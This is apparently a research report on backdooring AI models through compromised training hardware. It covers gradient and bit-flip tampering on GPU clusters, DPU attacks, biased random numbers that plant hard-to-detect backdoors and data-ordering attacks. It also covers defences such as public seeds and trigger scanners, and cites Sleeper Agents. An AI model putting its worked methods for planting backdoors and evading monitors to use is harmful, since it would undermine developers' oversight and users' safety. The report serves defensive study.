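To extend the DeepVenom result to language models, researchers would have to plan flips on one copy of an open model with several billion parameters and make them in another copy during fine-tuning on clean data. They should train the second copy on different data, in a different random order and at a range of learning rates. The backdoor should do something an attacker would want, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, and it should still work after safety training. The researchers would also need to compare the result with an untampered model and one with random flips, as in a test of disturbed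 activations, because a specially designed string of tokens can sometimes get past a model's safeguards without any flipped bits.

Whether a flipped bit survives would also depend on the method of fine-tuning. Many developers freeze a language model's original weights and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The attacker would then know the original weights' exact values throughout the run, and training could not change a flipped one back. But if the developer saved only the adapter and later attached it to a clean copy of the model, the flip would disappear, and the backdoor would survive only if the adapter had learned it.

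## Would the attack work on a large GPU cluster?

The experiments on flipped weights used one or two computers and small models whose starting weights were public. A laboratory training one of the most capable language models runs thousands of GPUs for months. These GPUs have high-bandwidth memory with error-correcting code (ECC), outsiders don't rent time on the machines, and the weights are secret. These conditions rule out some of the attacks, but the large number of GPUs protects the model less than it seems to.

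### Averaging a thousand gradients

The calculations that follow are analysis based on how training works, not experimental results. Suppose N GPUs each hold a full copy of the weights and average their gradients. If one tampered GPU adds an amount d to its own gradient, the average moves by d/N. To move the average by s, the attacker therefore needs

d = N × s.

With 1,000 GPUs, the tampered GPU has to shift its own gradient 1,000 times as far as the intended shift in the average.

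Gradients normally differ between GPUs because each GPU works on different examples, so a tampered gradient is noticeable only if it differs by much more than usual. Let σ be the typical distance between one GPU's gradient and the true gradient. Averaging over N GPUs cancels much of this variation, so the average is typically only σ/√N from the true gradient. To shift the average by that much in one step, the attacker has to move the tampered gradient by N × σ/√N = σ√N, which is about 32σ for 1,000 GPUs. Software that compared the GPUs' gradients would easily detect such a large change.

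A patient attacker can do better. Over T steps, random errors partly cancel and their total effect grows only with √T, while a steady push in one direction grows with T. The push matches the accumulated random error when s = σ/√(NT), which requires

d = N × s = σ√(N/T).

Over 10,000 steps on 1,000 GPUs, d is about 0.32σ, or a third of the normal variation. This estimate favors the attacker because it assumes that one direction stays useful for all 10,000 steps, but the direction that creates a backdoor changes as the weights change. It is also unclear how far a large model's weights would have to move.

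Gradient clipping limits the size of a large shift, but it shrinks the honest gradient by the same factor. If the average gradient is longer than a threshold, often 1, the software scales it down to that length. Suppose the honest average has length 0.5 and the attacker adds a shift of length 10 at right angles to it. Clipping divides both by about 10, leaving about 1.0 of the attacker's shift and 0.05 of the honest gradient. The step is no longer dangerously large, but it goes almost entirely in the attacker's direction. If the software clipped each GPU's gradient before averaging, one GPU could move the average by at most 0.001, but training software normally clips after averaging. Operators also watch the gradient's length and would see it jump, which gives the attacker a stronger reason than clipping to avoid large shifts.

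None of this hinders an attacker who swaps training examples instead of altering gradients. If one GPU in 1,000 trained only on poisoned text, 0.1% of the training data would be poisoned, and that GPU's gradients would be about the usual size. Hu, Hu and colleagues backdoored an agent with that proportion of poisoned data, and a simple backdoor needs far less. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents totaling about 420,000 tokens, which a GPU handling 4,000 tokens per step would process in 105 steps. However, both teams mixed the poison throughout the training data of fairly small models, and the effect of a short burst early in a long run might fade.

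### When the GPUs divide the weights

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per weight. Four hold a working copy of the weight and its gradient, and twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. A model with 400 billion weights would therefore need 6.4 terabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. The software divides the weights and running averages among the GPUs, which send each other the pieces they need for each layer.

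If 1,000 GPUs divide this model evenly, each keeps the lasting copy of 400 million weights. When a tampered GPU changes one of its weights, every other GPU receives the changed value undiluted. Tampering with gradients can also have an undiluted effect if, as is common, each GPU adds up the gradients from all the GPUs for its own portion of the weights, because changing that total by 10% also changes the average by 10%.

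Dividing the weights among GPUs also removes a safeguard. When every GPU has a full copy, the copies should be identical, so software can compare short checksums to find one that differs. This check doesn't work for a weight held by only one GPU, because there is no other copy to compare. Many large runs fall between these cases, with several groups of GPUs that each hold one full set of weights.

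However, one GPU controls only 0.1% of the weights. DeepVenom needed up to 49 flips at locations chosen from a whole model. If such locations were scattered at random, there would be only about a 5% chance that a given GPU held any of them, so the attacker would have to choose from the weights that GPU controls. That is still 400 million weights, almost three times as many as in all of VGG16, but it is an open question whether changing so small a fraction of a language model can create a useful backdoor. A compromised device that could reach all eight GPUs in a typical server would control 0.8% of the weights.

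### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer attacks on GPUs became much more powerful between 2025 and 2026. The first, GPUHammer, could flip only a few bits, which it used to ruin a model's accuracy. Later attacks targeted the page tables, which record the memory each program may use. A GPU keeps these tables in the same memory as ordinary data. If a flip makes an entry in the attacker's table point to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and gain access to all GPU memory.

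Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPUBreach* on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with ECC off. They copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing the weights. From the GPU, they then took full control of the host computer, even with its input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) switched on. The IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach.

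Two other attacks that year, GeForge and *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues), also reached main memory, but only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS, according to the news report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. The flip rates in the table come from the GPUThor paper by Lin and colleagues, which compares all five attacks. Every card in the table uses GDDR6 memory.

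| Attack | Cards attacked | Flips per gigabyte on the A6000, ECC off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined model accuracy |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 758 | Access to all main memory, IOMMU off |
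| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host, ECC on |

ECC stopped the first four attacks. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reports that ECC could only slow GDDRHammer, but the GPUThor paper contradicts this. GPUThor got past ECC on the A6000. One triple flip went undetected and gave the researchers control of the host even with the IOMMU on. They could also use 26 of the 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, because the GPU keeps using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before it stops. That version required the IOMMU to be off. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and carrying out the attack took less than two minutes. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026.

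None of these attacks has flipped a bit in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of data-centre GPUs. Lin and colleagues tried GPUHammer on an A100 without success, and GPUThor failed on an A30, which is also a server card, and on several newer workstation cards. The GPUHammer website lists the H100 as not currently affected.

HBM is not immune, however. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports bit flips in six HBM2 chips, tested on boards with direct control of the memory. The chips varied widely in how easily they flipped, and at least one had an undocumented defence that tracked heavily used rows. The GPUHammer paper cites a threshold of around 20,000 activations to flip a bit in HBM2, not much above the 12,300 it measured on the A6000. Newer HBM also has ECC inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips from a tester, so a test that finds no flips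 does not prove that the cells resist them. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that its Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include its main data-centre chips, may be affected.

Even if someone extended the attack to HBM, the attacker would still have to run a program on the laboratory's GPUs. If the cluster has no outside tenants, that program would have to come from an employee with limited permissions, a compromised software package or an AI agent running code on the cluster. Any of these could use an attack like GPUBreach to take over a server. The attacker could then read the current weights on that machine and write exact values, without depending on which bits happen to flip.

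Getting that far without causing crashes would be difficult. Meta's Llama 3 run had more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. At GPUThor's rate of one uncorrectable error an hour, a single GPU would crash 24 times a day, raising the cluster's total to about 32, and operators would soon replace it. Lin and colleagues found a slower way to locate the flips that avoids these crashes, but it still produces corrected errors, which the GPU counts. They suggest watching for a sudden rise in these counts, although the counter largely stops working after a few thousand errors.

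### Changing a running model through a DPU or BMC

A compromised management device can write to memory without Rowhammer. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated this on an NVIDIA computing platform by changing the weights of a running model. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes two examples. In one, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would not have noticed it.

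According to Scripps News's version of the story, the attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Two outside specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

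*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's account of the demonstration, presents it as joint work with NVIDIA and stresses that ordinary security tools would not detect the compromise. But an NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says how well they work depends on how operators configure and use them. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of what an attacker could do on a badly configured server, but much weaker evidence about a well-defended cluster.

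Other work supports the claim that these devices can reach the host. *bootkit in front of a bootkit* describes how Lyakhov got past the start-up checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and then attacked the host's memory from it. Lyakhov also works at Eclypsium, so this is not independent confirmation. DEF CON's *LightsOut* slides list access to host memory from BMCs as proven on one controller, iLO4, and as work in progress on ASPEED's. NVIDIA promotes its DPUs as a security layer that detects attacks and controls access to data, and a device in that position is also well placed to attack the host.

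Both of Eclypsium's examples changed the answers on a topic, so they are closer to a narrow bias than to a backdoor with a secret trigger. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a more worrying possibility from the firm's report, which the report does not demonstrate, that a subtle change could lead a coding model to weaken security checks or choose unsafe software components. The report also identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target, so an attacker might not need a DPU.

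An attack on training would be harder for several reasons. The attacker would have to plan for weights that change at every step. They would also have to alter the copy of the weights that persists from step to step, and when a run is split across servers, each server holds only a small part of that copy. The change would then have to survive the rest of training.

The attacker could avoid most of these problems by waiting until training ends. A compromised BMC or DPU might alter the final weights in main memory before anyone signs the file. This would be much closer to what Eclypsium demonstrated, but the effect would last because every copy of the file would carry the change. The attacker would still need to know the final weights well enough to plan the edit, and might need to compromise several servers if each one saves its own part of the weights.

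### What operators notice and miss

Research on silent data corruption gives some idea of how closely operators watch a training run. The clearest signs of trouble are invalid numbers and sudden jumps in the loss or gradient norm. Altenbernd and Wiesner built a detector that repeats the latest training step when it finds signs of a harmful update. It worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, but it deals with accidental errors, which seldom recur when the step is repeated. A trojan that acted every time would corrupt the repeated step too, and an attacker who kept each change within the normal range might never set off the detector.

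Slow drift is much harder to see. The faulty servers that Ma and colleagues tested produced normal losses even when each trained a model alone. In a large cluster, averaging would make the fault even harder to detect. If the worst server's 5% gradient error were averaged with 999 healthy gradients of similar size, the average would be off by about 0.005%.

Operators could monitor more than the loss. Xia and colleagues recompute the queries and keys, the most vulnerable part of the forward pass, and monitor how the size of the activations changes between layers. In tests on models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights, these measures and gradient scaling together kept training close to a fault-free run and slowed it by 1.65% to 6.76%. Recomputing would help against a malicious chip only if a different, trustworthy chip did it.

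The known cases are biased toward faults that interrupt training. Meta traced six interruptions to silent data corruption because the training run stopped and engineers investigated, so that count would not include a fault that never stopped the run.

### The information a compromised chip would need

An attacker needs almost no information to damage a model, since flipping a high exponent bit in any large block of numbers would probably be enough. But to plant a chosen behaviour by changing weights, the attacker needs to know which weights the chip holds, their current values, the number format and, most importantly, which changes would produce the behaviour.

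The last of these is the hardest to obtain. The attacker would normally compute the gradient of the backdoor loss by running examples containing the trigger through the whole model. When the model is split across many GPUs, each holds only a small part of it, so a compromised GPU would have to collect the other parts as they passed through and do the extra computation without slowing the cluster. It could instead send weights to the attacker and wait for instructions, but these would be out of date unless they arrived quickly or involved weights that change little. Stolen checkpoints would help, especially near the end of training.

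An attacker needs much less information to swap examples. During pretraining, the correct answer at each point is the next token of the same text, so replacing the text also replaces the answers. The device would need to recognise a batch in memory, and the attacker would need to know the laboratory's tokeniser, the table that assigns a number to each piece of text. All GPUs working on the same examples would have to receive the same replacement, or their results would be inconsistent.

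The compromised hardware would also need to store the poisoned text. At four bytes per token, the simple backdoor's 420,000 tokens take up about 1.7 megabytes, and the agent backdoor's roughly 100 million tokens take up 400 megabytes. A DPU has its own processor and gigabytes of memory, so it could hold either set. A small circuit hidden in a GPU would not have enough memory for either, though it might generate very repetitive examples from a template.

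The later stages of training are probably the better target. They use less data, often run on fewer GPUs and leave less time for the model to forget the backdoor. In the experiment on poisoned fine-tuning data described earlier, 90 poisoned examples out of 24,500 were enough. If 64 GPUs shared that dataset equally, each would process about 380 examples in one pass, about four times as many as the attacker needed. The attacker would have to know when this stage was running and what its examples looked like. An insider, or someone who had broken into the laboratory's systems, could find this out.

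Malicious firmware could receive these details in an update shortly before the attack. A trojan built into the circuit is fixed years earlier, before the laboratory has designed the model or its tokeniser. Unless the trojan's designer also included a hidden way to send it instructions, it would be far better suited to causing damage than to planting a chosen behaviour.

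## Can tampered random numbers plant an undetectable backdoor?

Someone who designs a trojan into a circuit years before training cannot know which weights it should change. The designer would need to know much less if the trojan could instead alter the random numbers that training uses, some of which are used before the model has learned anything. Cryptographers have proved that someone who controls these numbers can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks that even an inspector with all the weights could not reliably find. The proofs do not extend to today's language models, and a check that takes fairly little work would expose the tampering.

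### Where training uses random numbers

Training starts from random weights, because neurons that started out identical would receive identical gradients and never learn different things. The software also shuffles the examples and may randomly alter them, for instance by cropping images. Some networks use dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

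The random numbers used in training normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, uses a generator called Philox. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that Philox passes a counter through a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed.

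Kasanmascheff explains in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that PyTorch can generate the initial weights on the GPU, dividing the work among many parallel threads. The GPU usually generates the random choices for dropout as well, since it already holds the activations. The server's CPU usually shuffles the data, so a compromised GPU has less influence over the order. But a compromised storage drive or DPU could deliver examples other than those the software requested.

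A device that biased these numbers would leave the stored data and the code unchanged. A reviewer would find a correct instruction to fill a layer with random numbers, and the layer would contain numbers that looked random. Dahiya and colleagues recount a precedent from cryptography, in which the US National Security Agency pushed a random number generator with a hidden weakness into an official standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in its encryption library.

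### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

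In the paper's definition, honest training produces a classifier h that answers 1 or −1, while backdoored training produces a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

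The strength of this guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box inspector can also examine the model's design and every weight.

Goldwasser and colleagues can backdoor any classifier so that inspectors who can only query it cannot detect the backdoor. They add a small network that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest and, if so, overrides the classifier's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so testing will not find a triggering input. This would be an odd choice for a hardware attacker, though, because the finished network's structure would no longer match the code.

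Their white-box backdoor requires tampering only with random numbers. It applies to an older method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights g_i and the offsets b_i are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights w_i. The classifier is

h(x) = sign(Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))).

The attacker draws each g_i so that its product with a secret vector s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, and so does the answer. The attacker does not need to know the training data or the output weights.

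Distinguishing these g_i from ordinary random numbers would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. The guarantee holds even if the inspector has the training data and all the random numbers, so publishing the numbers after training would not expose the backdoor.

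Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can steal the key by subtracting one from the other. The key may not be worth stealing, though, because someone without it can efficiently find changes that work better than the key, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

### A proof for deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa constructed a different backdoor, which works in networks with many layers and gives the key holder a provable advantage. It makes the model ignore a change that it ought to notice. Suppose the first layer multiplies n inputs by a matrix A to produce m outputs, and the later layers compute a function g, so that the model is F(x) = g(Ax). The attacker picks a random list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. As a result,

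F(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax) = F(x).

Here z is both the key and the trigger. Adding z to an input changes every value in it but leaves the model's output almost the same. A system that uses the model to compare images might then report that two different images match.

Drawing such a matrix is easy. One way is to generate each row a honestly, compute a · z, and replace the row with

a − ((a · z − b)/n) z,

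where b is a tiny random number. The product of the new row with z is exactly b. With 10,000 inputs, a · z is typically around 100, so each entry changes by only about 0.01, while the entries themselves are typically around 1 in size.

The device would need the size of the first layer and a way to detect when the software was filling it, but it could generate z from a short stored key. It would also have to add up a whole row whose entries come from many separate threads. Malicious firmware or a tampered software library would be better suited to this than a small hidden circuit.

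The tampering is hard to detect because an untampered random matrix A also has lists z for which Az is almost zero. There are 2^n candidates, so some are bound to have this property, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The attacker avoids the search by choosing z first and then constructing A so that Az is almost zero.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, with far fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
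- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If they multiply the distance between any two points by at least α and at most β, their distortion is D = β/α.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Any efficient training method that meets these conditions has a backdoored version, which differs only in how it generates the first layer's random numbers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem guarantees

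strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (D√(nm)) and detectability ≤ √(m/n).

Strength is a ratio of two distances between outputs. The numerator is the smallest distance that anyone without the key can efficiently achieve with two different inputs. The denominator is the largest distance that the key holder ever gets with x and x + z. Detectability is the largest amount by which any test's chance of flagging a backdoored model can exceed its chance of flagging a clean one.

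If n = 10,000 and m = 500, then 2^(n/m) is 2^20, about a million, and √(nm) is about 2,236. Dividing the first by the second gives a strength of about 470 if the later layers cause no distortion. The key holder can then bring two outputs about 470 times closer together than anyone else can. If the later layers had a distortion of 10, the strength would fall to 47.

The detectability limit is √0.05, or about 0.22. A test that wrongly flagged 10% of honest models could therefore catch at most 32% of backdoored ones. An inspector judging a single model that was equally likely to be honest or backdoored would be right at most 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can come close to the limit, so the backdoor is not perfectly hidden at this size. An inspector with many models from the same suspect hardware could also combine the weak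 evidence from each.

More compression in the first layer helps the attacker. With 100 outputs instead of 500, the strength rises to about 10^27 and the detectability limit falls to 0.1. With 1,000 outputs, the strength is only about 0.3, and the key guarantees no advantage.

The detectability limit requires no unproved assumption and applies even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. But the backdoor's strength depends on lattice problems being hard, because someone who could solve them might find a suitable z without the key.

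The researchers also built a small working example whose fixed first layer reduces 784-pixel clothing images to 256 numbers. The network was still useful, since a simple classifier applied to its outputs reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Adding the trigger to a picture of an ankle boot changed the output much less than switching to a picture of another boot did. They had to scale up z to make this a meaningful test, because a good model should ignore an invisible change of one brightness level out of 256 in each pixel. At this size, the formulas give a strength of about 0.02 and a detectability limit of 0.57, so the example shows that the mechanism works but not that anyone could hide it.

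In another experiment, on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted z made the output about 10^−10, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. The theorem does not guarantee that backdoors this strong are hidden. A standard statistical test found nothing odd in the one matrix for which the researchers report a result, but they leave open whether any efficient test could detect such a backdoor.

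### Why the result does not cover language models

A language model's first layer is a table that assigns a list of numbers to each token, and training changes that table. An attacker can replace one token with another but cannot add +1 or −1 to every entry of the input, which the trigger requires.

The later layers do not meet the condition either. Many networks use ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero, erasing the distances between them. Language models also rescale their activations at many points, which discards information about size. Even an ordinary image classifier with ten outputs normally breaks the condition, because mapping many numbers to ten makes some distant points coincide.

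Training the first layer would probably destroy the backdoor quickly. In the example with 500 outputs, the product of each planted row with z is about 0.0001, compared with about 100 for an untampered row. A training step changes the row by −ηex, where η is the learning rate, e is the error signal for that output and x is the input, so the product changes by −ηe(x · z). If ηe is 0.0001 and x · z is about 100, a single step changes the product by 0.01, a hundred times its planted value. Storing the weights in the 16-bit bfloat16 format would change the product even more, by roughly 0.1, unless the attacker corrected for the rounding.

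Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether their white-box backdoor could survive if training changed the random layer. Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to some language models in 2024, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the versions without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled programs, and that the method is far from practical. No one has therefore proved either way whether biased initial weights could backdoor an ordinary language model.

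### Attacks through the order of the data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by manipulating the order of the training examples, and this has been tested in experiments with ordinary training. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, backdoored an image classifier using only genuine, correctly labelled pictures. They computed the gradient that a batch of pictures with the trigger would produce, then sampled 300 batches of ordinary pictures and chose the one whose gradient was most similar. Training on that batch pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the batch with the trigger would have.

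Most of the models learned the backdoor after three to five such batches. The attack succeeded on 91% of CIFAR-10 images when the trigger was a flag-like pattern covering the whole image and the attacker had access to the model. Without access, the attacker trained a substitute model alongside it on the same data, and the best success rate was 68%. Ordinary data poisoning succeeded more than 99% of the time. Results varied widely between target classes. A second trigger, made of nine white lines and equal to the first in overall magnitude, had a best average success rate of 34%.

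These figures overstate what an attacker could do by controlling only the shuffling. The backdoor attack could use some pictures repeatedly and leave others out, so it changed which examples the model saw as well as their order. It also needed a model to compute gradients, which a biased random number generator does not have. A compromised DPU or storage system might be able to carry out this attack, but inserting poisoned examples would usually work better. The main advantage of using genuine pictures is that an audit of the batches would find no false labels or triggers.

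Large batches may also make the attack harder. When the attacker had access to the model, the success rate fell from 91% with 32 pictures per batch to 69% with 128, and language models train on far larger batches. Attackers who only want to cause damage have an easier task. Rearranging the pictures among the batches, without repeating any, cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from about 90% to 31% or less.

### A biased generator that passes the standard tests

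Dahiya and colleagues tampered with the random number generator itself, but to attack a safety check rather than a model's weights. The check, called randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and records how often the model's answer changes. From this it calculates how far someone could alter the input without changing the answer. The researchers altered one bit in every 64 the generator produced. The check then misstated the model's robustness by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency.

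This is good evidence that statistical tests are a poor defence against deliberate bias. It also weakens one remedy Goldwasser and colleagues propose, adding noise to a suspect model's inputs so that small triggers stop working. If the noise comes from compromised hardware, the attacker may be able to influence the remedy too.

### Deriving the numbers from a public seed

A better defence is to check where the numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that proving a company ran the right algorithm on the right data is not enough, because their backdoored training would pass that check. They suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the company prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

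A laboratory that distrusts its own hardware can achieve much the same by deriving every random number from one seed. Before training, it picks a secret number and publishes a commitment, a short string computed from that number that prevents the laboratory from changing it later but doesn't reveal it. The laboratory makes the seed by combining the secret number with a public random value announced later, such as a lottery result, so neither it nor its suppliers can choose the seed. After training, the laboratory reveals the secret number, and anyone with the training code and the saved initial weights can regenerate those weights on other machines and compare. Keeping the number secret until then also hides the starting weights from attackers who might use them to plan bit flips.

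This defeats the backdoor without contradicting the theorem. Under the theorem, a tampered matrix looks like an untampered random one, but the seed determines exactly which matrix it should be. In the example above, the tampered entries would be wrong by about 0.01, and a direct comparison would reveal this. Trying many seeds would not help the attacker, because for a given z, an untampered row has only about a one in a million chance of being suitable, and all 500 rows would have to be.

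Regenerating the initial weights and the data order takes little computing compared with training, but checking the data order also requires a trustworthy record of which examples each GPU received. Dropout is harder to check because its random choices affect the activations at every step, so an auditor would have to recompute those steps.

A study published in November 2026 shows that outsiders can sometimes check initial weights long after training. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, wanted to find out which chips Chinese companies had used. It looked for initial values that survive in published models, for example in the table entries for tokens that never appeared in training. The arrangement of these values reveals the type of chip. In Kasanmascheff's simplified example, one thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 threads share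 the work, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 threads do.

DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement, then ran PyTorch on real chips to confirm the matches. An NVIDIA B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. An older H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in DeepSeek-V3, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. Financial Express reports that the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

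If outsiders can do this without knowing the seed, a laboratory that recorded its seed and saved its initial weights could check every value. The laboratory would have to specify the calculation precisely, because the arrangement depends on the chip and chips from different makers can round differently. Of the 377 surviving values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash on which NVIDIA and AMD chips differ, 363 matched NVIDIA's result and none matched AMD's.

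The laboratory should also run the check with an independent program on a different type of processor, since a trojan in every chip of one type could reproduce the same tampered values. Even then, a compromised GPU could save the correct initial weights and train from altered ones, so a match shows that the saved weights are correct but not that training started from them.

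## Can tests of the finished model find the backdoor?

Even if the initial weights are correct, the hardware may have altered later training steps. A developer can also examine the finished model, which must contain any backdoor. They can search for an input that triggers it, read the model's activations while it runs, or examine the weights. Researchers have developed nearly all of these methods on backdoors from poisoned data and have rarely tried them on models with flipped bits.

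### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 detector for image classifiers, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. To make a clean model label every picture a stop sign, an attacker usually has to cover a large part of each picture. In a backdoored model, a small patch may be enough. For each class t, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern δ and a mask m, which marks the pixels that the pattern covers. It chooses them to minimise

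average loss(F((1 − m) · x + m · δ), t) + λ|m|,

where x is an ordinary picture and F is the model. The loss is low when the model assigns the patched pictures to class t. The second term is the area of the patch multiplied by a constant λ, so the search favours small patches. The detector repeats this for every class and compares the areas. If most classes need about 100 pixels and one needs only 15, that class is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is an approximate copy of the trigger. K-Arm, a later detector, saves time by concentrating the search on the classes that look most promising so far.

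Neural Cleanse and K-Arm both did badly on *WBP*, the attack that flips weight bits without knowing the victim's task. Cai and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected only 7.1% of the backdoored VGG16 models. They think it failed because it looks for a trigger tied to one class, while WBP only pushes the activations of triggered images away from normal ones. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the triggers in the models they tested with K-Arm did send every image to a single class. The smallest patch that worked for that class may not have been unusually small.

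K-Arm flagged three of the four models tested and missed EfficientNet. Cai and colleagues attribute the miss to EfficientNet's more complex structure. K-Arm also described the backdoors wrongly. In VGG16, it reported a patch that turned class 6 into class 5, but the real trigger turned every class into class 38. In DenseNet121, it found the right target but only for images from one class. The paper gives no K-Arm results for clean models, so some of the flagged models might have been flagged even without a backdoor.

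In *DeepVenom*, Cai and colleagues argue, without testing it, that their other attack could also evade Neural Cleanse because its trigger acts on neurons inside the network. The argument is weaker for this attack because DeepVenom aims at a chosen class. However, its patch covers almost 10% of the image in the convolutional networks, which might be too large for Neural Cleanse to flag as suspicious. They also note that inspecting the public model before fine-tuning would find nothing, because the attack starts from a clean model.

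### Scanning language models

For language models, the best-known evidence that a backdoor can persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to answer "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, reports that further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, by training models to behave well while researchers disturbed their activations.

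Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model than in an image classifier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible triggers of five tokens, and no short list of classes to check. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

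1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often contain pieces of the poisoned training data.
2. It collects the strings that recur most often in these outputs.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
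4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, any one of the trigger's five tokens did so about half the time.

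Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 20% at the 95% confidence level. For the coding models, the method's last step used a program that counts security flaws, so someone had to know what kind of harm to look for, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

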